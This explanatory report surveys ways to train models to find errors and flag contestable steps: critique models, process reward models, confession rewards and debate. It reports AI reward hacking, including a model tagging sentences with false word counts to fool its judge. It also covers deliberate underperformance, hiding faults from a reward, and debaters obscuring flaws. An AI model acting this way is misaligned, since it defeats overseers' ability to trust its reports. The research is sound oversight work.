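Prompting and resampling find only some of the disputed steps, so the next option is to train a model to find them. Researchers have trained models to find faults for several years, but mostly faults that somebody can confirm, such as a bug in a program or a wrong line in a proof. A contestable step may be defensible, but the same methods could still train a model to flag it if someone supplied the right labels.

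Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of specialised examples. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own attempts according to how well they score. Fault-finding models use these two techniques in four main ways:

| Method | Data it needs | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written critiques | Answers, with critiques that people wrote | How closely the model reproduces those critiques |
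| Fine-tuning on ratings | Critiques, with expert scores | How closely the model's scores match the experts' |
| Process reward model | Solutions, with a right-or-wrong label on each step | The accuracy of the model's score for each step |
| Reinforcement learning for a critic | Answers to criticise, and a way to score the critiques | The scores that the model's own critiques receive |

### Imitating written critiques

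Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used the first method at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People wrote more than 6,000 questions about some 2,000 short texts, and each question called for a summary of one aspect of a text. They then recorded whether each of a model's answers had a flaw, and if it did, they described the flaw and wrote a better answer. One answer wrongly placed a story about "king Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game.

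A single model learned all these tasks together. People who saw its critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working without them. They also found the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 50 percent more often. Some of the extra flaws were trivial, though, and raters agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75 percent of the time.

Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model can detect but doesn't state. They sampled two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each answer had a flaw, and kept the answer it rated less likely to have one. The second had the model criticise both answers, and kept the one whose critique a person found less serious. In summarisation, the first method picked better answers and the gap didn't shrink in larger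 models, so the model evidently had information about the answers that its critiques left out.

Some of that information may not have been about flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could have recognised the style of a person who tended to write poor answers. The gap also depended on the task, and it was reversed for addition and a reading test. Still, a model could similarly detect that an argument is contentious, perhaps from its topic, without being able to name the disputed step. It could also find the step but have an incentive not to mention it, which is a problem with the reward and needs a different remedy.

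Smaller models can learn from written critiques too. *Digital Socrates* (2023) describes two models trained on 3,870 critiques of explanations, starting with the least carefully checked and ending with 198 expert-annotated ones. At most half of the critiques found no flaw. A flagging model would also need examples with nothing to flag, or it would learn to flag a step in every argument.

### Rewarding a critic for the bugs it finds

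A model that imitates people learns only from the faults that people noticed. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit, but it needs a reliable way to score critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, faced this problem when they trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews computer code. Someone rating a critique of unfamiliar code often can't tell whether it is right, so they had people plant bugs first:

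1. A contractor edits code that a model wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor, who knows where the bug is, ranks the critiques.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

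Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63 percent of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about fifty minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would have needed about thirty times as much computing power in its original training to catch planted bugs at CriticGPT's rate.

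CriticGPT also invented bugs. It did so less often than ChatGPT, but both models reported many more imaginary or petty problems than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs as well as making more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised

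A larger λ favours longer critiques. Flagging has a similar trade-off, because a model that flags every step always includes the contestable one but doesn't help the reader find it. People working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false problems.

Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse, even at finding natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model worse. This is a problem for training a model to flag contestable steps, where there is no bug to plant. The nearest substitute may be an objection that an informed opponent has already made. Raters could then check whether the model flagged the step that the opponent rejects.

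Later work extends reinforcement learning to judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *J1* turns judgments about open-ended requests into tasks with a checkable verdict, using only synthetic training data. Its 32-billion-parameter judge beat OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks. The method needs a checkable verdict, so anyone using it to train a model to flag contestable steps would still have to decide which flags count as correct.

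### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, usually as the probability that the step is correct. The first step to score below a set threshold is the predicted location of the error. Of the four methods, this is the closest to flagging, because its output already marks a particular step.

The best-known training set is PRM800K, which has 800,000 human labels on steps in mathematical solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system trained on it solved 78 percent of a set of competition problems, far more than a similar system trained only on final answers.

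Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them instead. They run many rollouts from the end of a step and count the step as correct if most reach the right answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProcessBench* that this label depends on which model writes the rollouts, since a strong model can recover from a mistake that a weak one can't. They also object that models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Experts found an error in 51.8 percent of solutions with correct answers to the hardest problems, compared with 3.5 percent for grade-school problems.

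In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100 at locating errors, while one of the same size trained on estimated labels scored 31.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that estimated labels still give very poor results on this test.

### How well models locate errors

The test that Zheng and colleagues built contains 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems. A model has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. In one example, the solution correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°, but then relies on the false rule that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The model should name the step with the false rule and not the wrong answer that follows from it. The score is

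F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A model that passes everything scores zero. GPT-4o scored 61.9 in late 2024, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9.

Scores fell when the problems became harder. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected proofs that leading models wrote for recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps. One large process reward model dropped from 78.3 on the older test to 37.3 on this one. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. The weaker models accepted nearly every step as correct, so a weak flagging model might likewise find nothing to flag.

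The strongest models did better when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first one labelled wrong. GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, though several weaker models got worse. For flagging, it may therefore be better to have a strong model assess each step in turn than to ask it for the most contestable one.

Models can check their own work to some extent. Each of the three models that wrote the proofs was usually better at labelling its own steps than at getting them right. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that models locate their own errors more precisely when they write their reasoning as separate thoughts, which is another reason to number the steps of an argument. In that experiment, other models rather than experts decided where the errors were.

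The first error is harder to find than later ones. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use software tools, the best model labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8 percent of the time. A likely reason is that an early mistake makes many later steps look wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats finding the source of an error as a separate task. In an argument, too, a reader may object to "the gains outweigh the losses" only because they reject the earlier step "few jobs are lost", and the model should then flag that earlier step.

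By late 2026, researchers were using models to locate errors without human labels. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked errors in other models' reasoning and proposed corrections. A second model, gpt-6.1-sol, checked 48 of the marks and confirmed 42 as real errors, but accepted only 33 of the 42 corrections. The two models could make the same mistakes, so experts might confirm fewer.

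A model can also pick the right step for the wrong reason. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the critic correctly identified the second step of a solution to a handshake problem as wrong, but its correction gave 22 handshakes when the answer was 12. The researchers therefore required a working correction as well as the right location. A flagging model could similarly be required to state an objection that someone who rejects the step would recognise as theirs.

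### Rejecting a bad step before continuing

All of these tests use finished solutions. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models check each step as they wrote it. A small add-on, which they call a gate, reads the latest step and either accepts it or makes the model replace it.

The labels for training the gate come from recoverability, the probability that the model will reach the right answer from a given point, estimated from rollouts. Rejecting every step that lowers recoverability is impractical because the effect of a single step is usually too small to measure. In one solution, the average change per step was about −0.05, and reliably detecting a change of that size would take roughly 1,600 rollouts before the step and 1,600 after it.

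The total drop since the start is much easier to detect. In that solution, recoverability fell from 0.89 to 0.19. With V₀ for recoverability at the start and Vₜ for recoverability after step t, the rule is to reject the first step at which

Vₜ ≤ (1 − τ) × V₀

If τ is 0.3, the gate learns to reject the first step after which recoverability is 0.62 or lower, and to accept earlier steps that leave it clearly above 0.62. Later steps get no label, because they may themselves be harmless and only continue from a bad position.

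Training has three parts:

1. The gate learns to predict the accept and reject labels.
2. It compares alternative steps written from the same point in the same solution, and learns to score an acceptable one above a bad one. The loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(−(zᵢ − zⱼ))), where zᵢ is the score of the acceptable step and zⱼ that of the bad one.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the gate by whether the final answer is right, compared with the average for other attempts at the same problem.

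In use, the gate allows up to eight attempts at each step and twelve rejections per problem. These are the average results on five sets of competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy with the gate | Text generated with the gate | Accuracy, majority vote of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21 times | 62.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% | 1.40 times | 30.2% |
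| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% | 1.28 times | 70.6% |

Accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points with 21 to 40 percent more text. The majority vote needed seven to eight times as much text as one attempt. Rejecting steps at random didn't improve Qwen3-14B, so the gate had learned something about which steps were bad.

Accuracy for Qwen3-14B dropped from 64.6 to 57.1 percent when the gate also learned to reject all the later steps below the line, and to 58.5 percent without the paired comparisons. The pairs matter because a gate can look accurate overall just by recognising hard problems. A flagging model could similarly learn that arguments about abortion contain disputed steps without learning which steps they are. If it were trained on pairs of steps from the same argument, one that informed readers accept and one that they reject, recognising the topic would not help.

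The labels don't carry over, because they require a program that can check the answer, and no program can check whether a $15 minimum wage should be adopted. Counting how many rollouts recommend the policy would be a poor replacement, because the gate would reject steps that make the recommendation less likely, such as a forecast of heavy job losses. Even with good labels, the gate shouldn't reject a contestable step, since the reader needs to see it.

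### A judge for critiques without an answer key

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is closer to the flagging problem because it covers questions with no accessible right answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on the expert ratings of conceptual critiques in LMCA. They wanted the judge to give a score without writing out its reasoning first, partly because the experts had left ratings but few explanations to imitate.

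The judge assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. Training on that average alone would have a flaw. The model could match a middling rating by giving half its probability to a very low digit and half to a very high one. The researchers instead give it a target for the whole distribution, a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If y is that rating on the digit scale, the target for digit k is

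tₖ ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / 2σ²)

and the loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's probabilities pₖ:

L = −Σ tₖ log pₖ

The width σ sets the penalty for a near miss. If σ is 1 and the expert's rating corresponds to 4, the target puts 40 percent of the probability on 4, about 24 percent each on 3 and 5, and about 5 percent each on 2 and 6. This spread makes sense for uncertain ratings.

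The test measures how well the judge ranks critiques of the same position. When the judge puts two critiques in the wrong order, the error is the difference between their expert ratings; otherwise it is zero. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that random scores gave an average error of 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced the error in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, even though Opus wrote out its reasoning and its scores were averaged over three tries.

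Longer training may close more of the gap. On one of the five divisions, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve. The twelve-pass version had only 262 critiques to learn from.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. The original model scored 29 percent of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10 percent of 42 equally poor critiques written by people. After fine-tuning, it scored none of the critiques in either group that high. Fluent, confident prose may have misled the original model. But the comparison is slightly unfair because the dataset's creators had used other models to select critiques, including some that those models wrongly rated highly.

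The judge kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so it hadn't just memorised the wording of bad critiques. Translation into Mandarin gave mixed results after three passes but good ones after twelve. Some other superficial cue could survive both changes, so these results don't prove that the judge follows the argument.

A model could write several objections to each step of its argument, use a judge like this to discard the worthless ones, and flag the steps that still face a serious objection. The judge would also discard some objections that matter, because bare disagreement gets a low rating even when many informed people share it.

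### From errors to contestable steps

People who build error benchmarks try to remove disputed cases, which limits what a model can learn about disputes. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, added up to two more if they disagreed, and discarded the solution if no three experts agreed. They discarded about 30 percent of solutions overall. The disputed solutions would be worth keeping for training a model to flag contestable steps, although disagreement about a mathematical step usually means somebody has made a mistake.

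Errors and contestable steps overlap, mainly in inferences. Zheng and colleagues count unwarranted assumptions and missing conditions as errors, and an unstated premise can look like either. In one of the proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The experts rejected the step, but an open model accepted it. A national forecast based on studies of prosperous cities has much the same gap. Practice on proofs might therefore help a model detect doubtful generalisations, but it is hard to see how it would help with a value judgment such as "the gains outweigh the losses".

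CriticGPT provides some evidence that fault-finding transfers between subjects. It was trained on code, but it also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, since the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had flagged a problem. Raters could also recognise these faults once they saw them, which may not be true of a disputed premise.

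Extended reasoning is a second, less direct test, because developers train it mainly on mathematics and code. It clearly helps in mathematics. Pandit and colleagues raised one open model's score for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6 by letting it reason for longer, while combining up to sixteen quick attempts by a smaller model had almost no effect.

The benefit of extended reasoning was much less clear on conceptual critiques. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. Extended reasoning reduced the ranking error in six pairs and increased it in three, but every difference was within the margin of error. Their best guess was that training on questions with checkable answers doesn't generalise to conceptual ones.

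The newer results are a little more encouraging. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050 and the original Qwen model's from 0.108 to 0.100. The test was small and compared reasoning with no reasoning at all. The 2025 models, by contrast, could write a short analysis even with extended reasoning turned off, as Claude Opus 4 did for the argument about Aunt Dahlia. Both results would make sense if a short analysis provides most of the benefit.

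Models have also improved at conceptual reasoning in general. Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026 that scores on their index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Training on checkable problems may have helped, but so may larger models and better data, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

Recchia and colleagues call it an open question whether step-by-step training in mathematics helps models find errors in medicine, law or biology. Their collection of flawed solutions could help answer it because it covers medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Testing transfer to contestable steps would require different labels. Researchers could train one model on mathematical errors, leave out that training for a matching model, and ask both to identify the steps in the wage argument that economists from rival schools reject. If the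 trained model did no better, the money for error labels would be better spent on having economists identify the steps they dispute.

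## Rewarding a model for exposing the weak step in its own argument

A model that can find the contestable step in its own argument may still have learned not to mention it. Suppose developers reward a model for convincing a judge, and its argument for a $15 minimum wage scores 0.8. If the model adds that many informed people reject its claim that the gains outweigh the losses, the judge is less convinced and the score falls to 0.5. If the developers add a bonus of 0.2 for an honest flag, the total is 0.7, so the model still scores higher by leaving the flag out.

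| What the judge of the argument sees | Reward for silence | Reward for an honest flag |
|---|---|---|
| The argument and the flag | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| The argument only, with a separate score for the flag | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |

If the judge sees the flag, not flagging the step earns more reward, so training will teach the model to stay silent. If the flag lowers the judge's score by 0.3, a bonus above 0.3 would fix this. But a flag on another argument might lower the score by 0.5, and the drop will probably be largest when the conclusion depends heavily on the flagged step, which is when a reader most needs the flag. If the judge never sees the flag, the score doesn't change, so any bonus gives the model more reward for flagging the step honestly than for staying silent.

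Separate scores aren't enough, because the judge still has to recognise an honest flag. Some arguments have no contestable step, so the developers must also reward the model for correctly reporting that there is nothing to flag. Suppose that report earns 0.1 unless the judge objects, while a flag earns 0.2 if the judge recognises it as honest and nothing otherwise. If the judge recognises only 40 percent of honest flags, then on an argument with a contestable step, an honest flag earns 0.08 on average, while "nothing to flag" earns 0.1 if the judge doesn't notice the omission.

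Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards with this structure. In one task, models judged whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" always earned an amount b. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, honesty about a buggy function pays better when

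p × r / b > 1

By the end of training, the model had largely abandoned the honest answer in most runs well below this threshold, but in none above it. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because rewarding only valid evidence made the model better at producing such evidence. When Bottman and Oblomkov instead rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed.

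The collapsed models still had the information they had stopped reporting. On a logic task, when given one random case of each kind, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity correctly told which was which 92 to 99 percent of the time. The problem was the reward, so more practice at finding faults would not have helped these models.

### When nobody rewards the report

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle to test whether a model that already admits its mistakes will keep doing so without a reward. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from examples to admit failed attempts, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

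Across 20 repetitions of this training, the model ended up solving between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles and admitting between 26 and 90 percent of its failures. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten runs continued from the same halfway point with different random samples and ended with admission rates between 11 and 88 percent. A developer who checked only the puzzle scores would have missed the differences in admission rates.

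Directly rewarding a model for flagging the weak step in its argument can make flags more frequent or restore them, but only while the model still sometimes produces them. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that appears in the model's samples, so training can't reward a flag that never appears. It is therefore safer to fine-tune the model on written flags first and to reward flags from the start of reinforcement learning.

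Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the spread in admission rates, but the model solved fewer puzzles. Larger models with 7 billion parameters showed a similar narrowing and solved slightly more puzzles. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families didn't show such a large spread, so the instability isn't universal.

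### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest existing system to a separately rewarded flag. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession, that covers the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep that reward and get more for admitting that it cheated.

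In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to deceive the judge that scored its confessions. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model was asked for texts such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at noticing violations. Although the same judge scored the confessions, they became more accurate, and by the end of training the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

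Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that earning reward by confessing honestly can be easier than by lying. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests, so fooling the tests earns more reward on average. A lie in its confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest confession earns more on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time. This threshold is fairly easy to meet, because the model can point to the cheating and the judge has to verify only that.

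Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had broken a particular instruction rather than that it was unsure. The result was reversed in one test, where the prompts included a warning that a model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed, which gave the model a reason to fail on purpose. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the reason. A flag could be incomplete in the same way if it marked "few jobs are lost" without mentioning that the evidence came only from prosperous cities.

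A model trained to confess uses the same weights for its answers and its confessions, so training one can still change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so the training cannot make that answer less persuasive or less useful. A model trained to flag the weak step in its own argument could use the same arrangement.

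### Paying a prover to assess its own proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, combined the two rewards instead of keeping them apart. They had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. So they trained the model to write a proof followed by an analysis of its faults and a score for the proof. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. As long as the answer follows the required format, the reward is

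R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the quality of its analysis. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately, and nothing if the model calls it correct.

The factor m closes a loophole that Shao and colleagues found while training the verifier. They first rewarded it only for matching the scores of mathematical experts, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To fix this, they had experts grade some of the verifier's analyses and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96,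 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Both figures are the meta-verifier's own grades, so experts might have found a smaller improvement.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a model can learn to assess its own work honestly when a verifier can check the assessment.

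Later systems have kept parts of the design. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof verifier whose reward comes from a meta-verifier that compares the verifier's analysis with an expert's. The full procedure, which accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all pass it, beat GPT-5.5 on unseen proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely copied DeepSeek's reward for Nvidia's olympiad system but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. The system still reached the gold-medal threshold in 2026, using other copies of the model to check its proofs. Rewarding self-assessment is evidently not necessary for good proofs, though it may still be useful for honest reports.

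Nvidia's result also shows how a second check can fail. The system's own verifiers and a jury of models from three other companies both put its competition score at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems where both sets of models gave the proofs more credit than the graders, who awarded one point each. In a separate audit, an invalid proof passed all 24 checks by three versions of Nvidia's model. Adding more models to check a flag may help little if they all misjudge what readers dispute.

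### How a model could game the flag reward

A model might flag a disputed but harmless step, such as the claim about what the politicians behind the first minimum wage law wanted. A judge who asks only whether the flagged step is disputed would give the model the bonus. The remedy is to multiply the share of informed readers who reject the step by how much belief in the conclusion depends on it. If half reject the historical claim but it changes belief in the conclusion by only 0.02, the product is 0.01. If 30 percent reject "few jobs are lost" and the dependence is 0.7, the product is 0.21. DeepSeek's reward handles a similar problem by requiring an overall score, since a model that mentions only a small gap in a fatally flawed proof will probably rate the proof too highly. An opposing model could also point out a more serious step that the first model didn't flag.

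Without a penalty for wrong flags, flagging every step is safer for the model than choosing which to flag. In a twenty-step argument with one contestable step, a model that flags all twenty is certain to earn the 0.2 bonus. Subtracting 0.05 for each wrong flag would leave it with a net score of −0.75. With that penalty, a flag is worthwhile only when the model thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the step is contestable. The developers could adjust the penalty depending on how much false alarms harm their readers.

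Rewarding flags too heavily has a similar effect. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised p × r / b to 3, two code models called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct after reinforcement learning, down from 80 and 74 percent before it. At a ratio of 2, neither model ended much worse than it started. In another run, they trained on buggy programs alone, and within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. This result is another reason to train on plenty of steps that informed readers accept.

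Starting with a large reward for honest answers and then reducing it may avoid both silence and false alarms. On a hard logic task, a model first trained with rewards only for answers it could prove stayed at least 67 percent honest after Bottman and Oblomkov reduced the reward for honest answers. Without that first phase, honesty at the same reward level fell to between 4 and 15 percent before partly recovering.

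Some models make false admissions even without a reward for them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. Developers should measure the rate of false admissions before training, since rewarding admissions could increase it.

A model could also write an easy flaw into its argument in order to flag it. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training one model both to write programs and to judge pairs of them. If both programs in a pair can be wrong, the model may start writing empty or trivially wrong programs, because judging them correctly is an easy way to earn reward. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the judging only on pairs with at least one correct program. The equivalent for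 flags is to give the bonus only if the argument reaches a set standard when judged with the flag hidden.

DeepSeek's weights leave a small incentive to submit a deliberately broken proof on very hard problems. Such a proof, with an accurate assessment, receives a guaranteed reward of 0.24. If every proof is either correct or fatally flawed, and the model's assessments of its serious attempts are right 70 percent of the time, a serious attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of being correct is above about 9.5 percent. OpenAI's design removes the incentive more directly, because the reward for the confession never reinforces the answer.

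Flattering the judge is the hardest of these to prevent. If the judge believes that the minimum wage dispute is about jobs, the model can earn its bonus by always flagging "few jobs are lost", even when readers mostly object that the argument ignores café owners. Models respond to what they believe a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke promises far less often, at a rate of 9 percent, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The paper warns that such a model might keep its promises only because it infers that somebody is grading honesty.

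The best remedy is probably to score flags against the recorded verdicts of readers with opposing views, without using the judge's opinion. Where no such verdicts exist, it would be harder to tailor flags to several judges with different views than to one. Letting the model judge its own flags would be worse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that a model rewarded by its own checks can raise its reward by approving more of its answers, and may end up approving nearly all of them.

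### Confessing an error and flagging a dispute

None of these systems has been shown to flag contestable steps. OpenAI tested confessions on misconduct and broken instructions, while DeepSeek and its successors worked on errors in proofs. Bottman and Oblomkov used tasks whose answers a program could check, as did Feng and colleagues. The closest match is the part of OpenAI's confession that lists judgement calls, because "the gains outweigh the losses" is a judgement call. The reward covers that list, but the 4.4 percent figure measures whether the model admitted breaking instructions, so it doesn't show how often the list included the right judgement calls.

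The argument that honesty is the easiest option is weaker when the model has to flag a contestable premise. A judge can count the words in a sentence once the model points to it, but needs to know what economists think to verify that an economic premise is contestable. OpenAI also found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for instance when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that doesn't know readers reject a premise is in much the same position, and rewarding it for honesty won't give it that knowledge.

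Training a model to report one kind of problem may still lead it to report others. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also began to admit hidden objectives.

Contestable steps also need a different reward from errors. DeepSeek's combined reward encourages a model to find and repair faults before it submits a proof, which is what a mathematician would want. A model rewarded the same way for a policy argument might remove the dispute by weakening the conclusion, for example recommending the $15 minimum wage only in prosperous cities. A reader who asked about a national minimum wage would then get an argument that leaves little to dispute but doesn't answer the question. Keeping the rewards separate, and using the flag's reward to train only the flag, avoids this incentive.

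## Using an opposing model to find the disputed step

An opponent has more to gain than the arguer from pointing out the weak step in an argument. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed using this to supervise AI systems. Two models debate a question, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. In the recursive form, one model breaks its claim into subclaims and the opponent picks the one it rejects. The first model then breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until the remaining question is small enough for the judge to decide.

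*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes the step that calls a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the live system uses, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the program.

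### Two rounds on the minimum wage

In the first round, model A presents the full argument for a $15 minimum wage, including the previously unstated premise 3a and the principle behind the final inference. Model B accepts that workers who keep their jobs will earn more, but rejects step 2, "few jobs are lost".

In the second round, A supports step 2 with two subclaims:

(2a) Where economists have studied similar increases, few jobs were lost.

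(2b) The places they studied resemble the rest of the country.

B accepts 2a but rejects 2b on the grounds that the studies covered only prosperous cities. The judge can look up which places the studies covered. The path from the conclusion through step 2 to 2b serves as the flag, and B's objection explains why 2b is disputed.

This can save the judge a lot of work. If A split every claim into five, four levels of splitting would produce 625 small claims, and the judge would have to check only one. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard problems this way, but their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

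The debate goes differently if B rejects 3a, the premise that low-wage workers' interests should decide the matter. A might reply that these workers need the money more than café owners do, and B might reject that too. Facts won't settle the question, even if A and B keep breaking it into smaller claims. The debate has still located a dispute, which is enough for a flag. But the judge can only pick a winner by their own values, so training on those verdicts would teach B which premises this judge dislikes.

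A single debate also pursues only one line of disagreement. B's attack on step 2 doesn't show that B accepts step 3a, so finding all the contestable steps would take several debates, preferably with opponents who argue from different positions.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Recursive debate relies on the opponent identifying which subclaim to reject. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how this can fail, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation.

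In the standard example, A claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but not what they are. A splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but B would have to factor the number to know which, and no one knows an efficient way to do that. So B has to guess. If one subclaim in ten is false at each level, B will follow the flaw through three levels only once in a thousand debates.

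In ordinary recursive debate, a dishonest debater gains by hiding the flaw in its argument, because an opponent who can't find the flaw can't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

This problem limits every method of flagging with or without an opponent, because knowing that an argument is wrong doesn't tell anyone which step to mark. Suppose A supports "few jobs are lost" with twenty industry forecasts. An economist might have good evidence that the total predicted job loss is too low and still find each forecast reasonable. Rewarding a model for naming the faulty forecast would then mostly reward lucky guesses. The accurate flag would mark all twenty forecasts as probably too optimistic when taken together. A model needs that option, or it will learn to flag a single step with more certainty than the evidence supports.

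Disputes about values suffer less from this problem, because someone like the café owner knows which premise they reject.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to stop requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The author of the argument becomes the prover, and the opponent becomes an estimator who only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
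2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
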